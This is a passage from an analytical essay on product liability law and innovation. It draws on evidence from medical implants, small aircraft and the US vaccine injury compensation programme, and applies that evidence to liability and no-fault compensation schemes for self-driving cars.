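Dawid and Muehlheusser then replace strict liability with a negligence rule. The company pays for all the damage if its cars fall short of a set safety standard, and for none if they meet it. Because its liability ends once it meets the standard, the company spends more on early research instead of less, to get there sooner. After that, only its customers give it a reason to improve, so in the long run its cars are as safe as they would be with no liability.

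The best standard in the model does more good than any level of strict liability, counting accidents, research costs and what buyers gain from the cars. A regulator who banned sales until the cars met a similar standard would achieve much the same. Under strict liability, the best share of accident losses for the company to pay is zero.

That best standard would allow cars on the road with about 8.5 accidents per 100 a year, 15 per cent more than conventional cars. In the model, an earlier launch therefore means selling cars that drive less safely than people do. Society still gains because some buyers value the convenience highly and because the company improves its cars faster once it has sales to protect. The model gives less support than its headline results suggest to the original argument, which was about companies withholding machines already safer than people.

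The negligence rule also works well in the model partly because the company knows the standard in advance and the standard never changes. Juries judge a design only after a crash, so a real company can't be sure it has done enough. The model leaves out competitors too, and a company that feared losing customers to a rival would probably launch sooner.

All these effects depend on some of the harm falling on people other than the company and its buyers. Dawid and Muehlheusser point out that if buyers bore all the damage the company didn't pay for, price changes would exactly cancel any shift of liability between the company and buyers, as in the example of the driver who cancels her $500 insurance policy.

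### Research spending by manufacturers

When McGuire surveyed companies in 1988, about a third said the threat of liability had led them to make their products safer. An equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products, according to Dawid and Muehlheusser.

In a 1993 study, Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore looked for both effects in data on large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They compared each company's research spending with its liability costs, both relative to sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased research spending by 15 per cent. More of the extra money went into products than into production methods, as one would expect if companies feared claims over defective designs.

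At very high levels of liability, companies with higher liability costs did less research, the reverse of the pattern at lower levels. Viscusi argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that companies facing such costs often do best to withdraw a product or never introduce it.

This study compared different companies, so it can't show that liability caused the research. Companies that do a lot of research sell newer products, and newer products may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi and Moore themselves found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs, and Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are difficult to separate. More research doesn't necessarily mean that products launch earlier.

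An experiment by Viscusi with state court judges comes closer to the decision in premise 4. He asked them to choose, on behalf of a drug company, which of two drugs for medical scans to market. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could be from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 per cent of the judges chose the old one. They explained that a company attracts less blame for a familiar danger than for a new one. If company lawyers think as these judges did, they will sometimes advise against releasing the safer product.

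### Medical implants after the suppliers left

The clearest case of liability reducing innovation began when Vitek, the leading manufacturer of a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990 after unexpected problems with the implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers had told manufacturers that they were not responsible for testing implants, but many of these suppliers still stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

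In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared the number of US patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with the number for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

Galasso and Luo found that American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which faced the same patients and courts but could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the decline was largely due to the loss of suppliers, rather than to patients losing confidence in implants or implant makers fearing lawsuits against themselves.

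Polymer research didn't decline, even at DuPont. Implants brought polymer suppliers little revenue, so they could avoid the risk by leaving that market. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they don't subtract the injuries that some of the devices might have caused.

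This is good evidence that liability can stop useful products, but it concerns companies that had little to gain from the product they were sued over. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can't escape the risk without giving up its main business. Its suppliers of chips and sensors may be more like DuPont, since many of them earn most of their money elsewhere. A law that protected suppliers would deal with that problem without reducing the robotaxi company's own liability.

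An earlier study by Galasso and Luo (2017) suggests that liability can instead encourage safer products. When American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Doctors at risk of a lawsuit have more reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries, so liability had apparently increased demand for such equipment.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and counted their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical devices. While a group of major lawsuits was in progress, about seven years on average, the defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the type named in the lawsuits. Their competitors also applied less often, but the drop was smaller.

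Liability may delay safer products partly because a redesign can become evidence against the company. If the company releases a safer version during a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers may argue that the first version must have been defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before changing a design, and companies that follow this advice may delay the improvement that the lawsuit was supposed to encourage.

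The slowdown didn't affect other types of device, and new applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Companies' patenting did not slow. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. In this industry, lawsuits delayed some products for several years and made later ones safer.

### Small aircraft and the people who fly them

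Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that the increase reduced sales of new planes by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

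If Nelson and Drews are right, liability kept people in older, more dangerous machines, as Huber feared. Their argument is weakest where it blames liability for the fall in sales, because aircraft makers in the early 1980s also faced a deep recession and high interest rates that made planes expensive to finance. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022), an essay in Works in Progress, treats the cause of the collapse in sales as an open question.

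In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protected manufacturers of small planes from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how this protection affected accidents. The manufacturers could no longer change planes that old, so any effect had to come from the people who owned and flew them.

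Tabarrok reported in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent when its manufacturer's liability ended. That is about 86 accidents for every 100 that would otherwise have happened.

The explanation is that liability works partly as insurance for the user. If a pilot crashes and the manufacturer has to pay, the pilot's family receives some compensation. Without that compensation, the pilot and the family bear more of the loss, so the pilot has more reason to avoid risky flights and maintain the plane. Economists use the term moral hazard for the weaker incentive that insured people have to take care. Most of the improvement seems to have come from people flying a little less and in different conditions, which meant giving up some flights they would have liked to make.

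Protecting a manufacturer from liability can make people safer by encouraging them to take more care, but only if they have some control over accidents. A pilot has a great deal of control, as does someone who is supposed to supervise a partly automated car. Passengers in a driverless taxi have almost none, so protecting Waymo would not prevent accidents by making its passengers more careful. Pedestrians have some control, but they already have strong reasons to avoid being hit.

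The study also doesn't show what happens to new designs. Manufacturers remained liable for planes under 18 years old, so they still had a reason to make new ones safe. A law that protected makers of self-driving cars as soon as the cars were on the road would remove that reason.

### Whether product liability makes products safer

The case for accepting some delay is that liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that it makes widely sold goods much safer. A company whose products injure customers loses sales, and regulators often require safety features anyway. Buyers wanted electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, so carmakers were fitting it before regulators made it compulsory. Liability improves safety when buyers and regulators both overlook a danger. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower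 that throws stones because it lacks a shield.

The evidence comes from three industries in which liability rose sharply. The rate of fatal accidents in small aircraft fell more slowly than before. John Graham, who studied car safety from 1950 to 1988, found no measurable effect of liability on road deaths. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

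According to Polinsky and Shavell, legal costs in product liability cases come to about $100 for every $100 that victims receive. Companies pass these costs on through higher prices, which discourage people from buying useful products.

The vaccine example also shows how liability could drive a product off the market without improving it. If a company expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and no change to its product would reduce that sum, the damages work like a tax. They give the company no reason to improve the product and a strong reason to stop selling it, as several vaccine makers did.

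Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the studies measured only what happened when courts moved from negligence to the stricter rule that a maker is liable for defects. Even if that change had no benefit, it wouldn't show that products would be just as safe if injured customers couldn't sue at all. They say that Polinsky and Shavell cite no study that even tried to measure how safe products would be without such lawsuits.

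Goldberg and Zipursky also object to the choice of industries. An aircraft maker has to prevent crashes for its planes to be any use, and a vaccine maker can't easily change the design, so neither is much like a maker of ordinary products such as toasters. They point to a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability affected design more than regulation or concern for reputation did. However, the executives often couldn't tell what changes the law required.

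Both sides cite Graham's case studies of particular car defects, such as the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Polinsky and Shavell stress that liability was never necessary for an improvement, because customers or regulators would eventually have brought it about, while Goldberg and Zipursky stress that liability seemed to bring it sooner in some cases. Speed matters a great deal when a dangerous product is already on sale. Goldberg and Zipursky mention defective Firestone tyres that probably killed several hundred people before a recall, which suggests that buyers and regulators may react slowly on their own.

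Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that market pressure and regulation depend partly on lawsuits. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that newspapers then report and regulators investigate. Removing lawsuits could therefore weaken the incentives that Polinsky and Shavell expect to replace them. Goldberg and Zipursky add that people injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whatever the effect on accident rates.

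In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They say that whether liability is justified depends on the product, and that their critics call the case for it easy without discussing its costs. They also note that their critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates.

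Much of this dispute is about who has to prove their case when the evidence is thin. Polinsky and Shavell are right that nobody had measured a clear fall in accidents, but the studies used crude data, and Graham's could easily have missed a modest effect because many other things change road deaths. Galasso and Luo found safer medical devices in 2024, which is newer evidence for Goldberg and Zipursky's side.

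Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability is weaker for self-driving cars because it concerns liability to customers. They accept that the case for liability to strangers, such as people living near a chemical factory that explodes, is stronger. Strangers can't punish a company by refusing to buy from it. Robotaxi passengers are customers, but pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars are strangers, and they would make many of the claims.

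### Whether liability held back self-driving cars

Marchant and Lindor warned in 2012 that liability could delay self-driving cars. Waymo has since built a large service without general immunity from lawsuits, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving system remained in use after the *Benavides* verdict. Cruise closed, but liability accounted for little of its losses.

Liability also seems to be a small part of what a robotaxi ride costs. At the injury claim rate in Waymo's study with Swiss Re, claims averaging $1 million each would cost about 8 cents a mile, or 40 cents on a five-mile ride with a $20 fare. Legal fees and a rare enormous verdict would add to that, but the total would have to be many times higher to determine whether the service was worth running.

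Companies had other reasons to wait. They first had to make the technology work, and the suspension of Cruise's permit showed that regulators could stop a fleet within weeks. Dawid and Muehlheusser report that Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, said the public would not tolerate self-driving cars even if they caused only a tenth as many deaths as conventional ones. A company that agreed with him would have delayed its launch even if nobody could sue it.

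Delay may have done a lot of harm, whatever caused it. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Under most of their assumptions, the earlier launch saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

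Kalra and Groves made this projection before any company offered the public rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. They assumed that driving on real roads would help the cars improve, so an early launch would bring later benefits as well. They estimated how much harm a delay could do, but not how much delay liability had caused. By Waymo's figures, its cars are now about as safe as RAND's stricter policy would have required.

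Waymo's growth is also limited evidence that liability does not delay safer products, because its cars are much safer than the machines that liability penalises most. If liability had kept every machine that was 15 per cent safer than human drivers off the road, the cars that remained would look much like Waymo's. The same would be true if liability had made no difference and only a very safe car could satisfy regulators and the public.

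Waymo also has Alphabet's financial backing. If fear of lawsuits kept investors from funding a start-up with a modestly safer machine, there would be no crashes or sales to study. The founders could say what stopped them, but they would have a reason to blame the law rather than their product.

A better test would compare places that protect manufacturers to different degrees, as Helland and Tabarrok compared planes on either side of an age limit. If liability were the main obstacle, companies would launch earlier, and with less thoroughly tested machines, where the law protected them. The comparison would have to allow for weather, traffic and regulators' permits, which also affect where companies start. It would also have to count injuries, because more launches would not show that the protection had made anyone safer.

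## Vaccine injury compensation

Since 1988, the United States has protected the makers of routine vaccines from most lawsuits over side effects. Congress did this because manufacturers were leaving the market, and vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause. People with vaccine injuries can claim compensation from a public fund without proving that anyone was at fault.

### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976, the federal government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a new strain of swine flu. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers' liability, so the manufacturers refused to supply the vaccine until Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuit over it.

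The National Academies' *Vaccine Injury Compensation and Liability Remedies*, a 1985 committee report, notes that the government accepted liability for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, if it began within ten weeks of vaccination against swine flu. About 45 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December 1976, and the epidemic never came.

The law secured the vaccine supply, but neither the manufacturers nor the people they supplied paid for the injuries. The committee warned that paying such claims from general taxes could hide the true cost of vaccination.

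### The whooping-cough vaccine

The next crisis concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents blamed the pertussis component for seizures and brain damage, although later research cast doubt on whether it caused lasting damage. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 suits a year against the vaccine's makers.

Two of the three American manufacturers of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccine stopped selling it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Lederle's production problems in 1984 led to a national shortage. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) criticized two verdicts that year for resting on the theory that the country should have had a different vaccine policy, which in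 effect let jurors overrule public health officials.

In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) estimate how much lawsuits added to the price of the DTP vaccine by comparing it with DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis component. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 73 cents and a dose of DT cost 71 cents. By 1986, the gap had grown to $14.04, which was 96 per cent of the price of DTP.

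Some of that gap may have come from a lack of competition. With two rivals gone, Lederle could charge more, whatever its legal costs. Danzon and Pereira find that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality help explain why companies leave American vaccine markets, so lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the withdrawals.

Some children went without the vaccine because of the higher price. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. Vaccination also protects people who come into contact with the child, so the harm would have spread beyond their families.

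The National Academies committee set out ten possible responses in 1985. One was to let prices rise enough to cover the lawsuits, with a promise that federal buyers would pay the higher prices. Another was to send every claim to a compensation board first but leave the injured person free to sue afterwards. The committee noted that this would not fully remove manufacturers' uncertainty. Congress still chose something close to it in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, but added limits on the lawsuits that could follow. The Act took effect in October 1988.

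### How a claim works

The programme covers 16 vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Before the programme can cover another vaccine, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress must tax it, and the health secretary must list it in a regulation.

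The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) carries $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund, which held $4.70 billion in November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). At the rate of spending in the 2025 fiscal year, that would last almost 23 years without new income.

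An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. Doctors at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, review the medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, an officer of the federal claims court, decides the case without a jury.

The special master starts with the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must begin. One listed injury is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that starts within minutes or hours. If a listed injury begins in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the petitioner must offer a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause it, show a logical sequence of cause and effect, and show that the timing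 fits.

The contents of the table can therefore decide a case. In 1995, the health department narrowed its definition of brain injury to exclude lasting seizure disorders. Families whose children had such disorders then had to prove that a vaccine had caused them, which was much harder.

A successful petitioner receives the cost of care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and the payment for a death is $250,000. Congress set these amounts in 1986 and has not raised them, although prices have roughly tripled. The federal study of crash costs values a death at $11.3 million, and the fund pays about 2 per cent of that. The fund also pays the petitioner's lawyers, usually even when the claim fails, if the petitioner had reasonable grounds and acted in good faith.

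Petitioners who accept the judgment give up the right to sue the manufacturer. Those who reject it may sue, as may those who withdraw because the special master has not decided within 240 days. They can still claim that the company made a faulty batch or gave inadequate warnings, but warning claims generally fail if the company followed federal rules and warned the doctor. A company faces punitive damages only if it broke those rules, committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information.

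### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Under the Act, manufacturers were not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. The Act did not mention suits over a vaccine's design, and courts disagreed about whether a side effect was unavoidable if a different vaccine would not have caused it.

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP injection in April 1992, when she was six months old. Doctors later diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay. A special master rejected her parents' petition, but the fund paid $126,800 for their legal fees and costs. They then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

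The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Bruesewitz family six to two in February 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that if courts could consider other designs, no side effect would ever count as unavoidable, because a vaccine without the harmful ingredient could always have avoided it. He also pointed out that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act regulates manufacturing and warnings in detail but has no provisions on how to compare designs.

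Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. In their view, a side effect was unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. This standard is close to the risk-utility test that courts apply to cars. *The Appellate Corner* explains that it would have let injured people sue over a safer alternative. The dissenters also doubted that regulators alone would push companies to improve vaccines enough.

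Scalia replied that nobody knew how much extra cost or lost protection the dissenters' test would allow. A jury might have to compare the vaccine with one that existed only in a laboratory. The 1986 House committee report had raised the related problem that jurors find it hard to side with a manufacturer that did nothing wrong when a badly injured child has no other source of help.

The majority claimed only that Congress had reasonably left judging vaccine designs to regulators, not that regulators do it better than juries. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, thought the case was close on the statute's wording alone.

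SCOTUSblog noted that the ruling probably also blocked thousands of suits by parents who blamed vaccines for autism. Philipson and colleagues report that families had filed more than 5,000 autism claims with the programme by 2009, although the CDC, the FDA and leading medical bodies had found no causal link between autism and thiomersal, the preservative the families blamed.

### Claims, awards and delays

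HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts about 30,100 petitions from the start of the programme to 1 August 2026. Of the 26,670 that had been resolved, 13,310 were compensated and 13,360 were dismissed. The fund had paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees.

Petitioners have done better recently. Of the decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 74 per cent succeeded. Manufacturers shipped about 5.65 billion doses of the covered vaccines in those years. HRSA reports about one successful claim per million doses, but the rate calculated from its own figures is almost two. About 60 per cent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, so a successful claim does not establish that it did.

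Most of these claims differ from those that led to the Act. Flu vaccine, which many adults get every year, accounts for three-quarters of the successful petitions filed since 2006. In 2017, the health department added shoulder injuries from injections to the table. The average award fell from about $780,000 in the 1998 fiscal year to about $138,000 in 2025.

A decision takes two to three years on average, though the Act gives special masters 240 days. The law limits their number to eight, and they had more than 3,400 cases waiting in September 2025, or over 425 each. The number of new petitions in the 2025 fiscal year was 62 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Rizek says the programme is still faster than ordinary injury lawsuits.

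The programme is also cheaper to run than product liability litigation. Over its lifetime, the fund has paid petitioners' lawyers about $13 for every $100 that went to petitioners. That rose to $45 in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were more small claims. Polinsky and Shavell put the figure for product liability cases at about $100. The programme's figures leave out the special masters, medical reviewers and government lawyers, whom Congress funds separately, so the real saving is smaller than these figures suggest.

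### Prices, supply and safety after 1988

The price of DTP fell soon after the programme began. Philipson and colleagues report a drop of 64 per cent, from $21.26 a dose in 1987 to $7.73 in 1995, including tax. DT became slightly more expensive over the same period, so cheaper production is an unlikely explanation.

The lower price of the DTP vaccine still included a charge for injuries. Congress at first taxed each vaccine to match its estimated liability costs. The tax on DTP was $4.56, about a third of the $14.04 that lawsuits had apparently added to the price in 1986. If these estimates are right, buyers paid about three times as much to cover lawsuits against manufacturers as they did to cover the expected claims through a fund.

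This is the best evidence in the vaccine case for premise 2, that makers can pay more than the cost of the harm. It isn't conclusive, because the fund saved money partly by limiting what victims received. The 1986 price may also have included a monopoly profit and an extra margin because Lederle feared a ruinous year.

Philipson and colleagues estimate that the price cut raised the vaccine's total benefit to buyers and makers by 29 per cent. They assume that a 1 per cent fall in price increases sales by 1.25 per cent, a figure based on what happens when drug patents expire. Demand for a vaccine that schools require is probably less sensitive to price. If so, the lower price mostly saved buyers money without protecting many more children.

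The Act did not end shortages. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that campaigned against vaccine lawsuits, counted eight between 2000 and the mid-2000s. It blamed price controls and a new wave of lawsuits over thiomersal, which lawyers argued were outside the Act. Even without lawsuits, a production problem can cause a shortage if a market has only one or two suppliers.

Companies have introduced many vaccines since 1988. The Act probably helped by making the business less risky, but the government also increased demand. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for flu vaccination in 1993, and a programme that buys vaccines for poorer children started the following year. Advances in biology also made some new vaccines possible. Simply comparing research before and after 1988 would therefore overstate the Act's effect.

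Philipson and colleagues also say that vaccines did not become less safe, but they present no data on injuries. They rely on an economic model in which the FDA requires a minimum level of safety. Suppose the FDA requires a trial with 10,000 people, and fear of lawsuits alone would lead the company to test 5,000. Removing liability lowers the price without reducing safety, because the company must still test 10,000. If fear of lawsuits would have led it to test 20,000, removing liability could halve the trial, and the effect on welfare would be uncertain.

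They think the first situation is more common, since drug companies rarely run larger trials than the FDA requires. But even a large trial can miss a side effect that harms one person in 100,000. They accept that lawsuits may make up for weak enforcement and that, after 1988, companies may have had less reason to make existing vaccines safer. *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (DeLong, 2013) contrasts their view with Shavell's argument that lawsuits add an important layer of safety.

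The history of the whooping-cough vaccine supports neither side clearly. During the 1990s, American doctors switched to DTaP, a new version that uses purified parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions. Companies made this improvement after the Act had removed most of the threat of lawsuits. But Japan had used vaccines of this type since 1981, and the FDA did not approve one for American infants until 1996. DTaP's protection also wears off sooner than the old vaccine's, the kind of trade-off between safety and effectiveness that Scalia doubted juries could judge.

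### A tax that does not reward safety

In the late 1990s, Congress replaced the separate taxes with a flat rate of 75 cents for each disease. The table compares today's tax with the number of successful claims per million doses, calculated from HRSA's figures for petitions filed between 2006 and 2024.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Successful claims per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus alone | $0.75 | 36 |
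| Influenza | $0.75 | 3.1 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $2.25 | 1.2 |
| Hepatitis A | $0.75 | 0.4 |

The tetanus figure may be too high, because some petitioners who named the tetanus vaccine may have had a combined vaccine. Some claims are also for shoulder injuries caused by a badly placed needle, which no change to the vaccine would prevent. Even so, the tax has little relation to the number of claims.

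Suppose a company could halve the injuries from its flu vaccine for 5 cents a dose. Its tax would stay at 75 cents a dose, so it would save nothing. If the tax instead equalled the average cost of awards per dose, it would be about 42 cents, and halving injuries would save the company 21 cents a dose. The earlier system would not have given it that saving either, because every maker of the same kind of vaccine paid the same rate, and only Congress could change it.

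Other pressures have to replace the safety incentive that lawsuits would provide. The FDA can revoke a licence, and manufacturers and doctors must report serious reactions. The Act also requires the health secretary to promote safer childhood vaccines. Reputation also matters, because frightened parents may refuse a vaccine even if they can't sue its maker.

These pressures quickly took RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, off the market. It went on sale in 1998, and within a year the reporting system had recorded several cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction. The CDC stopped recommending the vaccine in October 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A lawsuit would have taken longer, but this response depended on officials who collected the reports, investigated them and acted on the results.

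### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines for many years, became health secretary in February 2025 and so took charge of much of this system. That August, his department revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines that had lapsed in 1998.

In October 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a wider plan to study vaccine injuries. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Reuters called the plan Health Secretary Kennedy's latest step to reshape immunisation policy (Aboulenein, *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*).

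Better monitoring would be valuable in a system largely without lawsuits, but critics doubt that this plan will provide it. Schwitzer (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s single-minded focus on vaccine harms*, quotes the epidemiologist Elizabeth Jacobs, who expects no reliable data from the changes and says they don't address cause and effect. Paying doctors for reports will probably produce more reports, whether or not vaccines cause more injuries. Researchers would still have to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people.

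Kennedy could also change the injury table, and the Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he may try to add autism or further brain injuries. Opponents could challenge such a rule in court, but if it survived, petitioners would no longer have to prove that a vaccine caused the added conditions. That could make the program much more expensive. About 6,000 awards of the average size paid in 1998, when most claims concerned children, would empty the trust fund.

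The same report lists several options for Congress, including more special masters and an automatic tax on every vaccine that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. Congress had adopted neither by May 2026.

### COVID-19 vaccines and the British scheme

Claims for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program rather than the main programme. Congress created it for emergencies under a 2005 law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act. In *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010) criticised such schemes for giving manufacturers "virtual immunity" while paying injured people modest sums, if anything.

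Since 1979, the British government has paid a lump sum, now £120,000, to anyone left at least 60 per cent disabled by a vaccine. Recipients can still sue the manufacturer.

| | US programme for routine vaccines | US emergency programme | British scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master, with appeals to federal courts | Health officials, with no appeal to a court | Officials, with appeal to a tribunal |
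| Source of the money | Tax on each dose | Federal budget | Government budget |
| Payment for pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | None | No separate payment |
| Petitioner's legal fees | Usually paid | Not paid | Not paid |
| Suits against the maker | Allowed after a claim, but not over design | Only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | Allowed |

The emergency programme requires people to claim within a year of vaccination, while the main one allows three years from the first symptom. By mid-2025, the emergency programme had paid fewer than 50 claims over all COVID-19 products. By March 2026, people had filed almost 11,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines. Moving these vaccine claims into the main programme would give its eight special masters more than three times their present backlog.

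The emergency law helped companies supply vaccines quickly during the pandemic, but a government can shield manufacturers from lawsuits and still compensate injured people better. The main programme protects manufacturers from suits over vaccine design and has paid more than 13,000 people. The British scheme pays without restricting lawsuits, though the government had to promise to cover some legal costs for COVID-19 vaccine suppliers, which still wanted protection when they had to deliver a new product quickly.

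### How far the comparison with machines holds

Vaccines are the strongest example of liability driving a beneficial product off the market. The case for copying the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act for self-driving cars or other machines depends on whether the conditions that made it workable also exist for those machines.

The FDA must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and it regulates manufacturing in detail, including a factory's plumbing. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Some states require permits for driverless cars, but not the controlled trials on thousands of people that vaccines go through. In the model by Philipson and colleagues, removing liability is safe only if the regulator already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce. A legislature would therefore have to create a strong licensing system for machines before it could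 use this model to justify removing liability.

Vaccines and safer cars both help people who don't buy them. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine, and a safer car is less likely to hit a pedestrian. Buyers have little reason to pay for these benefits, so a price rise can harm society more than it harms them. The effect is stronger for vaccines, because a disease can return once vaccination falls below a certain level, while the benefit of safer cars grows more steadily with the number on the road. Governments could subsidise either product and leave its maker liable.

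The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for the injured person. Most vaccine injuries happen to the person vaccinated, who also gains protection and pays the tax through the vaccine's price. The programme therefore works much like insurance that vaccinated people buy for one another. A self-driving car, however, can injure a cyclist who never chose to use one. A fund could pay the cyclist too, as several proposals for car crashes would, but a $250,000 limit on payments for a death would leave bystanders with most of the loss.

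Vaccines and robotaxis differ most in how easily their makers can correct them. Lederle's DTP vaccine first received federal approval in 1948, and the company was still selling much the same product four decades later. Changing a vaccine's design requires new trials and years of waiting for approval, so damages can't lead to a quick improvement. A robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet within weeks, and it learns far more from each crash than a vaccine maker can learn from a child's seizure. Protecting the robotaxi company from suits over design would remove the incentive to correct faults that it could fix quickly.

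## No-fault and manufacturer-pays schemes for autonomous vehicles

Several law professors have proposed no-fault compensation for people injured by self-driving cars, which would pay them without requiring proof that the maker was careless or the car defective. For ordinary crashes, about a dozen American states already use a version in which injured people claim first from their own motor insurers. "No-fault" refers only to what a victim has to prove, so a no-fault scheme can reduce the maker's bill, or make it larger but more predictable.

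### Funds for self-driving cars alone

In *Compensation at the Crossroads*, Pearl proposes a fund modelled on the vaccine programme. NHTSA would run it, and buyers and sellers would finance it by sharing a tax on each new self-driving car. The fund would cover deaths and injuries but leave property damage to ordinary insurance. It would exclude cars that need a human ready to take over, because drivers' mistakes would probably cause many of these cars' crashes and the claims could bankrupt the fund.

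An injured person would have to claim from the fund first. They could then accept its award and give up the right to sue the maker, or reject it and go to court. Pearl does not set an amount for pain and suffering, but notes that the vaccine programme and the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks both used a figure of $250,000. Makers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would have to share safety data with NHTSA and make the changes it asked for, such as installing a security patch by a deadline.

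Pearl estimates that a tax of $270 a car would be enough if makers sold 7.4 million self-driving cars a year. The estimate assumes that the cars would prevent 94 per cent of deaths and injuries. That would leave 6 per cent of 35,000 deaths, or 2,100, but Pearl counts only 1,050 and makes the same mistake with injuries. Correcting both raises the fund's payouts from about $2 billion a year to $4 billion, and the tax to about $530.

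The tax would still be low because Pearl values each death at only $1.4 million, which covers economic losses. At the $11.3 million that federal researchers use, deaths alone would cost the fund about $24 billion a year, or $3,200 for each car sold.

Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, propose a similar fund but leave most of the details to Congress. They suggest basing each maker's contribution on the miles its cars drive and excluding makers that deliberately violate safety standards.

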